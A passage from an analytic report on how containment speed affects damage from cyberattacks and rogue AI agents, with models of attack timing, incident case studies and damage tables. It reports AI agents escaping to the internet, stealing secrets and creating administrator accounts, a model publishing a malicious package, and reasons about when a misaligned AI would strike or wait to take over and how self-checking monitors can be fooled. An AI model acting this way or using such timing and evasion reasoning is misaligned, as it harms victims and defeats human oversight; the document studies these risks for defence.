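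If the copies can make further copies, responders can contain them only by stopping them faster than they multiply. Responders who need an hour on average to stop a copy will fall behind an AI that copies itself every 50 minutes. They would have to slow the copying, for example by cutting network connections, before they could reduce the number of copies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside leading developers could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments at that time but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

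### What automatic response can and cannot do

When a machine both detects and stops an attack, the response no longer takes the hours that people need. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built AIR, a system that checks an AI agent's work after each relevant use of a tool. The checks follow rules written in ordinary language, which can cover, for example, whether a sensitive file is now in an unprotected folder. If a rule applies, the agent follows instructions for repairing the problem and abandons its task. AIR then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

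Xiao and colleagues tested it on agents that wrote and ran code, carried out tasks in a simulated physical environment, or used a web browser. The table shows average times in seconds for dangerous tasks.

| Agent | Check | Response | Check and response together | Writing a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 6.9 | 10.5 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| Simulated physical tasks | 8.6 | 22.2 | 30.8 | 94.0 |
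| Web browser | 11.7 | 25.9 | 37.7 | 36.3 |

Even the slowest response took less than 40 seconds. At their busiest, the agents that attacked Hugging Face together averaged one recorded action every 11 seconds, so a check taking seven to 12 seconds would have been fast enough to interrupt them after an action or two. But AIR checks an action only after the agent has completed it. In 18 of the 25 categories of coding incident, including deleting files and posting them online, Xiao and colleagues did not assess repair because the harm could not be undone, though the new rule may prevent similar harm to others later.

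AIR also relies on the agent to judge and repair its own mistakes. That may work for an agent that has misread its task, but one trying to get around its operator's limits could report that nothing was wrong. A separate monitor that could cut off the agent itself would be safer. The times Xiao and colleagues report are therefore better evidence of how fast a check can run than of how fast anyone could contain a rogue AI attack.

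Automatic shutdown becomes disruptive if it often stops harmless work. AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, all in the simulated environment or the browser, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5% (at the 95% confidence level). At that rate, an operator running 100,000 harmless tasks a day would have about 3,500 of them wrongly stopped. The agents also failed 32 of the 85 tasks for other reasons, so they may not have reached some of the steps that would have tested the rules.

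The checks made safe tasks take about 1.4 times as long. Xiao and colleagues suggest running the checks in parallel on a smaller, faster model. When they had an AI model write the rules, some were too narrow, such as one that covered a metal fork in a microwave but no other dangerous object, and others were vague enough to cause more false alarms.

Stock markets limit the harm from a mistaken shutdown by keeping it short. US exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Only a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Shorter pauses can also work. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the price of one widely used futures contract began to recover almost immediately after a five-second pause in trading.

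A short pause lowers C in the earlier formula. If pausing an agent costs $1,000 instead of $100,000, a pause is worthwhile against the steady $10,000-an-hour attack once the chance of a real attack reaches 5%, rather than 83%. An operator could therefore let an automated system order brief pauses on weak evidence and leave longer shutdowns to people.

Markets have two advantages that operators of AI agents lack. An exchange can stop every trade on its own system, whereas an agent may be running on someone else's computers. Everyone can also see how far a stock index has fallen, but there is no agreed measure of how close an agent is to an attack.

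Gruetzemacher recommends such circuit breakers mainly for accidents, in which fast systems interact badly and separating them ends the problem. Against an AI trying to defeat the response, he prefers measures that people authorise one by one and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. A breaker that resets after 15 minutes would give such an AI another chance. But responders may not know at first which kind of incident they face, and waiting to find out would lose the benefit of the breaker's speed. An automatic pause that only a person can lift would suit both cases. Gruetzemacher also wants a breaker to disconnect the system if the breaker itself fails, so that an attacker gains nothing by disabling it.

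### Reporting deadlines are not containment deadlines

Governments have set deadlines for developers to report AI incidents to the authorities, but these deadlines don't cover stopping an attack. The 7-1-7 target for disease outbreaks, by contrast, includes a deadline for the early response.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law counts a loss of control as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an attack that only stole data might not qualify on that ground. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours.

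The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets the deadline for a first report at two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

Under the code, time limits start when a developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this on 20 July 2026, so a five-day limit would have expired on 25 July, five days after it had cut off the agents' route to the internet. Meeting that deadline would not have required OpenAI to contain the attack any sooner.

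Proposals in the US Congress cover reporting and shutdown. An August 2026 opinion piece from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*, describes a bill that would give developers seven days to report security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would then have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones. Another bill, which Lieu introduced with Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down advanced models in an emergency. That could shorten the time it takes to execute a shutdown, but only for models the developer still controls.

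Early reports can still reduce harm by helping other organisations recognise the same attack. Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence about the July attack, and a shared reporting channel might have helped them connect it sooner. A channel that gave organisations several days to report would help most with slow attacks, since a fast one could be over before the first report was due.

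## Attackers that choose when to be noticed

A faster response reduces damage only if there is still damage to prevent. An attacker that can plan may prepare unnoticed and then cause most of the harm at once. The estimate r × T fails for such an attack.

Suppose the agent in the logistics firm example spends 30 days collecting passwords and locating the firm's backups. It then deletes the records and backups together in ten minutes, destroying $3 million worth of data. Staff notice immediately and shut the agent out two hours after the deletion began. T is 722 hours, so the damage averages about $4,200 an hour, but the actual rate is zero for 30 days and then $300,000 a minute for ten minutes. Noticing the agent on day 29 would have saved all $3 million, while responding to the deletion in one hour instead of two would have saved nothing.

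The time from entry to detection and the time from first harm to containment are different quantities. The difference hardly mattered with the Slammer worm, which began doing harm almost as soon as it arrived. In a prepared strike, the two periods may start years apart. Most of the damage comes soon after the strike begins, so a fast response prevents little of it, but defenders may have had plenty of time to detect the attacker before then.

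### When to use a hidden capability

A secret way into a target's computers may stop working once an attacker uses it, because the target notices and closes it. It may also stop working while the attacker waits, because someone else finds the flaw. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model this tradeoff with three quantities:

- Stealth, S, is the probability that the capability will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
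- Persistence, P, is the probability that it will still work next year if the attacker does not use it.
- The stakes are what the attacker would gain by using it this year. The attacker knows the current stakes and how often each level occurs, but not when a high level will come.

The best policy is to choose a threshold and use the capability whenever the stakes reach it. If p is the chance of that in any year, G the average gain when it happens, and w the value today of a gain one year away, the capability is worth

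V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

which gives

V = pG ÷ [1 − wP + pw(P − S)]

In Axelrod and Iliev's example, a die roll sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6, and the discount factor w is 0.9. If a capability has a 0.8 chance of surviving a year unused (its persistence, P) and a 0.4 chance of surviving use (its stealth, S), the attacker does best to use it whenever the stakes are at least 3. The stakes reach that threshold with probability p = 4/6 and average G = 4.5 when they do, which gives the capability an expected value V of 5.77. Higher persistence raises the best threshold because waiting is safer. Higher stealth lowers it because the attacker is more likely to be able to use the capability again. Waiting is also more worthwhile when the stakes are usually low but occasionally enormous.

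A single devastating strike has low stealth and stakes that are uneven in this way. The table applies the formula to a capability that works only once (S = 0) and has stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, depending on the roll of the die, counting each unit of stakes as $1 million of damage to the victim.

| Chance that unused access survives a year | Attacker's best policy | Chance that the strike ever happens | Average damage if it does | Expected damage |
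|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Wait for a 6 | 100% | $32 million | $32 million |
| 80% | Strike on a 5 or 6 | 71% | $24 million | $17.1 million |
| 50% | Strike on a 4 or higher | 67% | $18.7 million | $12.4 million |
| 10% | Strike at once | 100% | $10.5 million | $10.5 million |

Expected damage falls as defenders search harder for hidden access, but the attacker adapts. When access has only a 50% chance of surviving each year, an attacker that still waited for a 6 would strike 29% of the time, and expected damage would be $9.1 million. Settling for a 4 or higher raises expected damage to $12.4 million. In the last row the strike is certain again, though it usually comes at a less damaging moment.

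Unused access can last a long time. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that over three years, other people independently rediscovered only 3% to 5% of hundreds of flaws in two web browsers. They expect attackers would use the flaws they have sooner if more effort went into looking for flaws. AI tools that find flaws quickly could have the same effect.

Axelrod and Iliev's case studies illustrate their model more than they test it, because the two researchers judged stealth, persistence and stakes after the event. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, relied on four previously unknown flaws, any of which someone might have found and fixed, so its makers had reason to hurry. China could have waited for years to halt its exports of rare-earth minerals, but it did so in 2010 during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain, which Axelrod and Iliev argue was too early.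 Japan released him within three days, but importing countries then invested in other sources. Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China had lost the ability to use the same threat again. That conclusion was too strong, since China restricted rare-earth exports in 2025 during a trade dispute with the United States.

### Regular resets, without detection

Defenders can limit hidden access even if they never detect it. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource, such as a server or a password. Either can take control at any time by making a move, which takes effort. The attacker's move is to break in, and the defender's might be to reinstall the server from a clean copy. Neither can see who is in control without making a move. Each tries to hold the resource for as much of the time as possible while putting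 little effort into moves.

Suppose the defender resets the server every d days and the attacker breaks in every a days, with a at least as long as d and neither knowing the other's timing. The chance of a break-in between two resets is d/a. A break-in comes halfway through the interval on average, so the attacker then holds the server for half of it, and its overall share of control is

d/(2a)

An attacker that breaks in every 28 days controls a server 12.5% of the time if the server is reset weekly, and 1.8% of the time if it is reset daily. The defender detects nothing in either case.

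Frequent resets can also make an attack pointless. Suppose the effort of breaking in is only worthwhile to the attacker if it gains at least ten days of control. If the defender resets the system more than once every 20 days, each break-in gives the attacker less than ten days on average, so its best response is to give up. This works for the defender only if resets take little effort. Van Dijk and colleagues think virtual machines could make this possible, because an operator can rebuild them from a stored copy.

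Resetting on a fixed schedule is risky if the attacker can tell when the last reset happened, perhaps by checking whether a stolen password still works. The attacker can then break in again straight after each reset and keep control most of the time. Resetting at random intervals prevents this.

FlipIt measures the share of time an attacker holds a resource, and van Dijk and colleagues distinguish the goal of keeping control from a "one-time mission". An attacker planning a single strike needs to hold the resource only long enough to prepare. Under weekly resets, a strike that needs 30 days of unbroken access cannot happen, one that needs two days succeeds after 71% of break-ins, and one that needs an hour succeeds after 99%.

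These figures assume that each reset removes the attacker completely. *FlipThem* extends the game to networks with many machines. In such a network, an attacker could return to a clean machine from one that defenders have not yet reset. It may also break in again. OpenAI finished rebuilding its package server early on 6 July 2026, and its agents were back on the internet within two days.

### Volt Typhoon: years of access without disruption

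The best-documented case of attackers holding access without using it for sabotage is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government says works for the Chinese state. China denies any involvement. The United States and its allies first described the group publicly in May 2023. According to TRT World's *US, allies, Microsoft allege attacks by China-backed cyber actor*, Microsoft said at the time that the group had been active since mid-2021, and had moderate confidence that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

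Official findings became firmer in February 2024, when the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies issued *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024). The advisory reported break-ins at communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The group had kept access to some networks for at least five years, about 130 times Mandiant's median dwell time for 2025. The US agencies judged with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt physical equipment if a major crisis or conflict occurred.

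They based this judgement partly on how little the group did. After obtaining administrators' passwords, it mostly stayed inactive, returning occasionally to check that its access still worked. At one victim it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. It used the victims' own administrative tools, deleted selected logs, and in some cases may have avoided logging in outside working hours. In one confirmed case it had reached a control system and could have moved to a second.

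Volt Typhoon fits all three of Axelrod and Iliev's conditions for waiting. Sabotage would reveal the group's access, which otherwise lasts for years, and would be worth far more in a war than in peacetime. But it is still only an inference that the group intends sabotage. CyberScoop's *Feds still trying to crack Volt Typhoon hackers’ intentions, goals* reports that a CISA official said in mid-2025 that the agency still did not know what would come of the intrusions. The security firm Dragos later found the group stealing sensor and operating data from utilities. That could be ordinary spying, though Dragos says such data would also help in planning precise attacks.

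Officials disagree about whether detection has removed the danger. In July 2025 an NSA official, Kristina Walter, said that the hackers had wanted to stay hidden in US networks and "really failed". An FBI official added that publicity had forced them to abandon earlier methods, according to The Record's *NSA: Volt Typhoon was ‘not successful’ at persisting in critical infrastructure*. But in May 2026 a US government web page stated that Chinese hackers had successfully placed malware and access points across critical infrastructure, according to The Washington Times (2026). Dragos's chief executive, Rob Lee, expects some compromised sites will never be found, especially at water utilities that lack the skills to search, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*.

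The group also began building a new network of hijacked devices before a US operation broke up its old one in December 2023, and relied on the new one more heavily afterwards. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) describes how early versions used each hijacked router for a single session and then restored it to its original state. In *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026), a researcher says the hackers took a new path through up to six networks and devices every time.

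For the five years of hidden access, r × T gives damage of roughly zero, apart from the cost of searching and cleaning up. That matches what happened, but it is almost no guide to how dangerous the access was.

### Would a misaligned AI wait?

Volt Typhoon serves a government with long-term plans. People who study AI risk disagree about whether a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, would be as patient.

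A rogue AI may have reason to wait before attacking. Many AI systems will be too weak to do great damage, and some may eventually be strong enough to take over. If few systems fall between these levels, few could do great damage but fail to take over. A system in between would probably recognise that it was too weak to take over and wait until it was stronger. Very damaging attacks that people eventually stop would then be rare.

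One reply is that the middle range is wide for humans, since many people could kill a large number of others but hardly any could seize a country. Misaligned AIs may also differ in what they want, and only those that want to take over have a reason to wait for the chance. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to know how a test would score them, and that information would have been useless to them after the test, so they had nothing to gain by waiting a year.

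Flawed systems might also misjudge their own strength. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, titotal (2024) argues that the most overconfident AI attacks first. In the essay's simplest simulation, 1,000 hostile AIs each estimate how long they must prepare. The right answer is ten years, and their estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two, but the first attack typically comes after about 3.8 years. With ten AIs, it comes after about 7.5 years.

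This result depends on the number of independent estimates. The first attacker is ready only if every AI's estimate is at least ten years. If each estimate independently has an even chance of being that long, the probability is one in 1,024 with ten AIs and one in eight with three. A thousand copies of one model might all make the same mistake, in which case they would count as a single estimate and the probability would be one in two. About 95% of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack ran on one model, so independence is a doubtful assumption.

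titotal also simulated AIs released one after another over five years, with later ones needing less preparation and judging it better. In the median run the first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature. The result reversed in a version that spread releases over 50 years and started with an AI that needed a century to prepare. The early systems' estimates, though too low, were so long that better systems overtook them and struck when ready. titotal stresses that all these numbers are illustrative.

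Even an AI that judges its chances correctly may be unable to wait. Its developer may replace it with a newer model, investigators may discover its plans, a rival AI with other goals may destroy it, or a government may ban systems like it. Each of these risks lowers what Axelrod and Iliev call persistence. An AI with a 90% chance of replacement within a year would be in the last row of the table above, where the best policy is to strike at once. It would have less reason to hurry if it expected its successor to share its goals and use whatever access it left behind.

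There are several objections to expecting early attacks:

- An AI might strike only when almost certain of winning. titotal replies that not every AI would be so cautious, and that one with enough to gain might accept a tiny chance of success.
- AIs might agree to wait and stop any that did not. titotal doubts that very different systems could trust one another enough, particularly if some were irrational.
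- An AI's abilities might grow so fast that it went from harmless to unstoppable before any weaker system attacked. titotal accepts that the argument would then fail, but considers such rapid growth very unlikely.

Impatient and patient systems could both exist, and people would then see the impatient ones first. The incidents of 2026 cannot rule out patient systems, because an AI that was successfully waiting would not appear among them. If operators removed the systems that misbehaved openly, those that remained would be more patient on average. Response plans based on the early incidents could prepare people for the wrong kind of attack. titotal adds that one failed attack might provoke others, as hidden AIs rushed to act before a crackdown, so responders might have to contain several at once.

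### Detection as prevention

Expected damage from a prepared strike is the probability that it happens multiplied by the damage it does. Suppose that the strike on the logistics firm would destroy $3 million, and that the firm has the same chance of finding the agent on each day of its 30-day preparation. If the firm would take 30 days on average to find the agent, the strike goes ahead 37% of the time, and expected damage is $1.1 million. If it would take 15 days on average, the strike goes ahead 14% of the time, and expected damage is about $406,000. Faster detection reduces expected damage here only by making the strike less likely, an effect that D = rT does not measure.

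The same reasoning applies to an attacker waiting for an outside event. If a suitable crisis occurs at random once every 20 years on average, and hidden access ends at random after five years on average, the attacker has a one in five chance of still having access when the crisis comes. If defenders find the access after one year on average, the chance falls to about one in 21.

Defenders who find an attacker should not always act immediately. Van Dijk and colleagues note that defenders try to hide what they know from an intruder so that it doesn't change its methods. An intruder that expects to lose its access also has a strong reason to strike with whatever it has. Closing one entry point while others stay open could set off the attack, so taking another day to find them all might lengthen T but reduce the damage. Waiting is risky because the attacker may already have planned to strike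 that day.

Records of past breaches are a poor guide to how much harm defenders prevent by finding a foothold before anyone uses it. If they find one after five years, the case enters the statistics as a very long intrusion with fairly low costs. That weakens the measured link between time and cost, even if finding the foothold prevented a disaster.

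## How much damage a faster response would prevent

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents kept their route to the internet for 12 days. Cutting that to 13 hours, or to one hour, could prevent nearly all the damage or almost none, depending on the kind of attack. Nobody has published estimates of the damage a faster response would prevent in rogue AI attacks, so the damage figures below are this report's own calculations, using published delays and rates where they exist.

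### Six containment times

The available delays do not all measure the same thing, and some need adjusting before they can stand for T.

| Delay | What it measures | T used below |
|---|---|---|
| 122 days | Median dwell time of spies and of North Korean IT workers in 2025 | 165 days |
| 14 days | Median dwell time of all intruders in 2025 | 19 days |
| 12 days | OpenAI's delay in July 2026, from the agents' return to the internet to the loss of their network access | 12 days |
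| 13 hours | OpenAI's response alone, after the alert of 19 July | 13 hours |
| 1 hour | Time that a malicious software package stayed on a public index | 1 hour |
| 5 minutes | An assumed target for a mostly automatic response | 5 minutes |

Dwell times leave out the response, so the first two delays, 122 and 14 days, need to be lengthened. In IBM's latest survey, as reported by SecureWorld, detection took an average of 183 days, and detection and response together took 247 days, or 1.35 times as long. Multiplying the two delays by 1.35 gives 165 and 19 days. Adding the survey's average response time of 64 days instead would give 186 and 78 days, so the 19-day figure is especially rough.

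The 13 hours run from OpenAI's alert on 19 July to when responders deleted the agents' new administrator account. If the alert had come at onset, T would have been about that long. The step from 12 days to 13 hours therefore shows roughly what instant detection would have achieved at OpenAI with people responding at the same speed.

OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports a different 13-hour figure. An Amazon coding agent called Kiro made unauthorised changes, and a cloud service was disrupted for 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error. The figure is the length of the outage, including repairs, so it is not a time to containment.

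The one-hour case comes from Anthropic's cyber evaluations, in which a Claude model published a malicious package on PyPI, the index from which Python programmers install software. According to Willison (2026), automated scanners removed it after an hour, but it had already run on 15 real systems. Outsiders stopped the package without Anthropic's help. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July 2026, stopped all cyber evaluations that day, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July.

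The 12-day figure overstates how long any one victim was under attack. Hugging Face contained its part of the attack in at most 2.4 days, and accounts differ on how much of that time passed before it detected the attack. Its own announcement suggests that it detected the attack on the last day, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If that report is right, detection came on about the first day, and faster detection would have saved Hugging Face little time.

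### Three attacks that can each cost $5 million

Suppose that three attacks can each do at most $5 million of damage, about the average cost of a breach in IBM's survey.

- The steady attack costs $840 an hour, the average breach's cost spread over its 247 days. It would take about eight months to reach the maximum.
- The doubling attack starts on one of 10,000 machines, each worth $500, and doubles every half hour until it runs out of machines. The message board that OpenAI's agents used grew at that pace in its first three hours, though that was growth in the number of agents and not in damage.
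- The front-loaded attack does half of its remaining damage every minute.

At 13 hours, the steady attack has cost 13 × $840, or about $10,900. The doubling attack has had time to double 26 times, so the ratio of compromised to clean machines is 2²⁶/9,999, or about 6,700 to one, and nearly all $5 million has been lost. The front-loaded attack finished long before then. The table gives the damage at each containment time and, in brackets, the share saved compared with the row above.

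| T | Steady | Doubling | Front-loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 days | $3.3 million | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| 19 days | $383,000 (88%) | $5.0 million (0%) | $5.0 million (0%) |
| 12 days | $242,000 (37%) | $5.0 million (0%) | $5.0 million (0%) |
| 13 hours | $10,900 (95%) | $5.0 million (0%) | $5.0 million (0%) |
| 1 hour | $840 (92%) | $1,500 (99.97%) | $5.0 million (0%) |
| 5 minutes | $70 (92%) | $60 (96%) | $4.8 million (3%) |

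For the steady attack, cutting containment time from 12 days to 13 hours reduces damage by the largest percentage, but cutting it from 165 days to 19 saves far more money ($2.9 million compared with $231,000). If 14-day intrusions take 78 days to contain rather than 19, cutting that time to 12 days reduces damage by 85% instead of 37%.

Against the doubling attack, instant detection with OpenAI's actual response time would have prevented about $750 of the $5 million in damage. Nearly all the benefit comes from then cutting the response time from 13 hours to one. An organisation that cut its detection delay from months to minutes would gain little against such an attack until its staff also responded faster.

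The same calculation can be done for the Claude model's package, using a measured rate. If systems had kept installing it at 15 an hour, the total would have reached 195 after 13 hours and 4,320 after 12 days. Removing it after five minutes would have limited the total to one or two. Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, stopping the trading after five minutes would have limited the loss to $51 million, saving about $410 million. Stopping it after an hour would have saved nothing, because the trading had already ended by then.

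### Where an hour is worth most

In the doubling attack, how much damage is prevented by responding an hour sooner depends almost entirely on when that hour falls. Half of the machines are compromised after 13.3 doublings (log₂(9,999)), which take 6.6 hours. In the hour centred on that moment, the compromised share rises from one-third to two-thirds, adding $1.7 million in damage. Total damage is about $460,000 after five hours and $4.3 million after eight. Containing the attack after ten hours would prevent less than $50,000 in further damage.

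The exact end point of a response therefore matters. If the doubling attack had started at OpenAI's alert of 19 July and ended five and a half hours later, when responders began stopping the runs, it would have cost about $920,000, compared with the full $5 million if it had continued for all 13 hours.

A different doubling time moves the valuable hours to another part of the table.

| Doubling time | Half of 10,000 machines compromised after | Step in the table that saves most |
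|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds (the Slammer worm) | 113 seconds | None; even five minutes is too slow |
| 30 minutes | 6.6 hours | 13 hours to 1 hour |
| 1 day | 13 days | 19 days to 12 days |

With a doubling time of one day, shortening the response from 19 to 12 days cuts the loss from $4.9 million to $1.5 million. The same reduction saves nothing against the attack that doubles every half hour. A claim about the value of responding a week or an hour sooner therefore means little without a doubling time.

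People using AI agents recently broke into an enterprise network in under 10 hours, which suggests how quickly defenders would have to respond to such attacks. The security firm Palo Alto Networks estimated that the intrusion would normally take about two weeks of human work, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026). A defender who needed 13 hours to respond would have been too late to interrupt it.

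The second attack was much faster, if the account is accurate. In IBTimes UK's *Living on Borrowed Time*, the security expert David Kennedy says that AI agents stole data from one of his customers and encrypted its entire file system in 14 minutes. He says the company noticed about four and a half hours later. Detecting the attack after one hour would not have prevented the theft or the encryption. Nobody has independently verified the account, and Kennedy did not name the company.

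The attack on Hugging Face progressed less evenly than any of the invented attacks. By noze's daily counts, a lockout at midnight at the end of 12 July would have prevented 6% of the agents' recorded actions. A lockout at the end of 11 July would have prevented 29%, and one at the end of 10 July would have prevented 72%. The 10 July lockout would also have prevented every theft of secrets from Hugging Face's machines, since the first theft came early on 11 July. The most valuable day to gain was therefore 11 July, in the middle of the attack, as in the doubling attack.

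### Whether time explains which attacks are worst

The other sense of "main driver" concerns differences between attacks. Containment times in the table run from five minutes to 165 days, a ratio of about 48,000, or 4.7 powers of ten. Damage rates run from the average breach's $840 an hour to Knight's $613 million an hour, a ratio of about 730,000, or 5.9 powers of ten. If attacks were spread evenly across both ranges on a logarithmic scale, and rate and time were unrelated, each variance would be proportional to the square of its range. Time's share would be

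4.7² ÷ (4.7² + 5.9²) = 22 ÷ 57 = 39%

Extending the slowest containment time to five years, as in the Volt Typhoon intrusions, raises the share to 48%. If no attack ended in less than an hour, the share would be 27%. All of these figures are below half, but the ranges depend on the most extreme cases someone happens to include, and the five-minute figure is an assumption.

Mandiant's data better show how widely detection times vary. In 2025 the median was 14 days, and 6% of intrusions went unnoticed for more than a year. If the logarithms of detection times follow a bell curve, the slowest 6% lie more than 1.55 standard deviations above the median. The standard deviation is then ln(365/14)/1.55, or 2.1, and the variance is 4.4. Detection times would therefore typically differ from the median by a factor of about eight.

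If damage rates (r) and times are unrelated, time's share of the variance in log damage is 4.4 divided by the sum of 4.4 and the variance of ln r. That share would be 78% if damage rates typically differed by a factor of 3, 45% if they differed by a factor of 10, and 17% if they differed by a factor of 100. Time and damage rate would contribute equally if rates typically differed by a factor of eight. Fitting the curve to the 61.6% of intrusions discovered within 30 days, instead of to the longest ones, raises that factor to about 13.

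Rates can differ by far more than that, even between incidents of similar length. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that an agent posted unauthorised advice, an employee followed it, and for nearly two hours sensitive data were open to employees who should not have had access. Meta found no misuse of the data. By contrast, the Claude model's package ran on 15 systems in an hour.

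By contrast, SQLServerCentral describes an attack in which criminals published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used programming library, on the same index. The versions were available for about three hours. People download LiteLLM about 3.4 million times a day, which implies up to 425,000 downloads in that time, though many would have been of an older version and one system can download a package repeatedly. The malicious versions were available for three times as long as the Claude model's package, but their hourly download rate could have been more than 9,000 times as high, so the choice of package mattered much more than the length of the exposure.

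Duration can still explain most of the variation in damage within a narrower group of attacks. Breaches of similar databases at similar companies probably do damage at fairly similar rates, so their totals could differ mostly because some last longer. The same can be true of attacks that are still doubling when responders stop them. In the doubling attack, raising T from one hour to six increases damage nearly a thousandfold. But once every attack in a group has run out of targets, duration explains none of the variation, and the worst attacks are those that could reach the most targets.

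### Faster response compared with other measures

Defenders can also lower the damage rate, reduce what an attacker can reach, or make each loss cheaper to repair. The table shows how much of the damage defenders would prevent by halving each of these quantities. "Pace" means the hourly damage of the steady attack, the growth rate of the doubling attack and the speed at which the front-loaded attack uses up its targets.

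| Attack and T | Halve T | Halve the pace | Halve the reachable targets | Halve the loss per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, 12 days | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Doubling, 12 days | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Doubling, 13 hours | 55% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Doubling, 1 hour | 67% | 67% | 0% | 50% |
| Front-loaded, 13 hours | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Limiting what an attack can reach reduces damage in the case where a faster response does not, when the attack has already run out of targets. The 0% for the steady attack assumes that half as many targets would still be enough to last it 12 days. Having fewer targets would also slow the doubling attack if it made new victims harder to find, as it did for worms that searched at random.

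Halving each factor is not a fair comparison, because some are easier to halve than others. T has the most room for improvement, since going from 12 days to one hour divides it by 288. Reach can also fall by a large factor. If the 10,000 machines were divided into 100 groups that the attack could not spread between, it could do at most $50,000 of damage even if nobody responded for 12 days. Without those divisions, responders would have to contain the attack within about three hours and 20 minutes to keep the loss that low.

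Slowing the spread works best when combined with a faster response. Suppose a limit on new connections, like the one Moore and colleagues discuss for worms, made the attack double every five hours instead of every half hour. The loss would still be $5 million with a 12-day response, but would fall to about $2,500 with a 13-hour response. The limit and the 13-hour response each save little alone, so planners who assess them separately when setting a budget would undervalue both.

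When an attack is over in seconds, defenders can only limit its reach beforehand and recover quickly afterwards. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes the closest real example. A coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task at PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, and deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours. No human could have responded in time to stop the deletion, but a working backup that restored service in three hours would have shortened the outage by 90%.

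The agent deleted the backups too, so backups help only if the attacker cannot reach them. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now target backup systems and delete stored copies from the cloud. He recommends keeping backups separate from the company's main login system, on storage where no one can alter existing data. The table's 50% reduction from halving the loss per target would disappear if the agent could delete the backups as easily as the data.

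### Published estimates of the value of speed

The published estimates closest to these calculations come from IBM's survey. *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (IBM, 2026) found that organisations that use AI and automation extensively in security saved $1.93 million. According to Fortra (2026), they also contained incidents 65 days faster than organisations that used none. Dividing the saving by the 65 days gives about $29,700 a day, but the same tools may also have reduced damage in other ways.

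SecureWorld attributes $3.18 million of the average breach's cost to detection, escalation and lost business. Counting only those costs gives about $12,900 a day. The steady attack's $840 an hour, or about $20,200 a day, lies between the two estimates. This agreement is weak support because all three figures come from the same survey. The survey also covers breaches that last for months, so it can't show how much damage responding an hour sooner would prevent in an attack that doubles every 30 minutes.

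Insurers have modelled much larger losses. Lloyd's and the modelling firm AIR Worldwide studied how the failure of one cloud provider would affect 12.4 million US organisations. Lloyd's' announcement of the study, *Failure of a top cloud service provider could cost US economy* (2018), gives a loss of $15 billion if a leading provider were down for at least three days. For an outage of three to six days, Dark Reading's *Financial Impact of Cloud Failure Could Hit $2.8B in Insured Loss* gives $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion, while Insurance Journal (2018) gives $5.3 billion to $19 billion.

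If the lower end of the narrower range is for a three-day outage and the upper end for a six-day one, the loss is $2.3 billion to $2.5 billion a day, or about $100 million an hour. That would be close to a steady attack, with losses growing about 120,000 times as fast as in the average breach. But the range could instead reflect uncertainty about the cost of an outage of any given length, and Lloyd's figure of $15 billion for three days is about twice what the steady rate would give.

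The cloud study also measures time until service returns, whether the outage was caused by a hacker, a lightning strike or a mistake. Customers lose money until then, even if responders have already shut out an attacker. In this model, saving two hours in restoring servers would therefore prevent as much loss as saving two hours in detecting the intrusion.

Lloyd's scenario of an attack on a major financial payments system resembles the front-loaded attack. Lloyd's and researchers at Cambridge estimate that it would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, a weighted average of scenarios ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. Lloyd's expects the heaviest shock in the first year, because an attack can take place in seconds, and full recovery by the third year. If the attack took only seconds, faster containment would save almost nothing, and nearly all the possible savings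 would have to come from prevention or quicker recovery.

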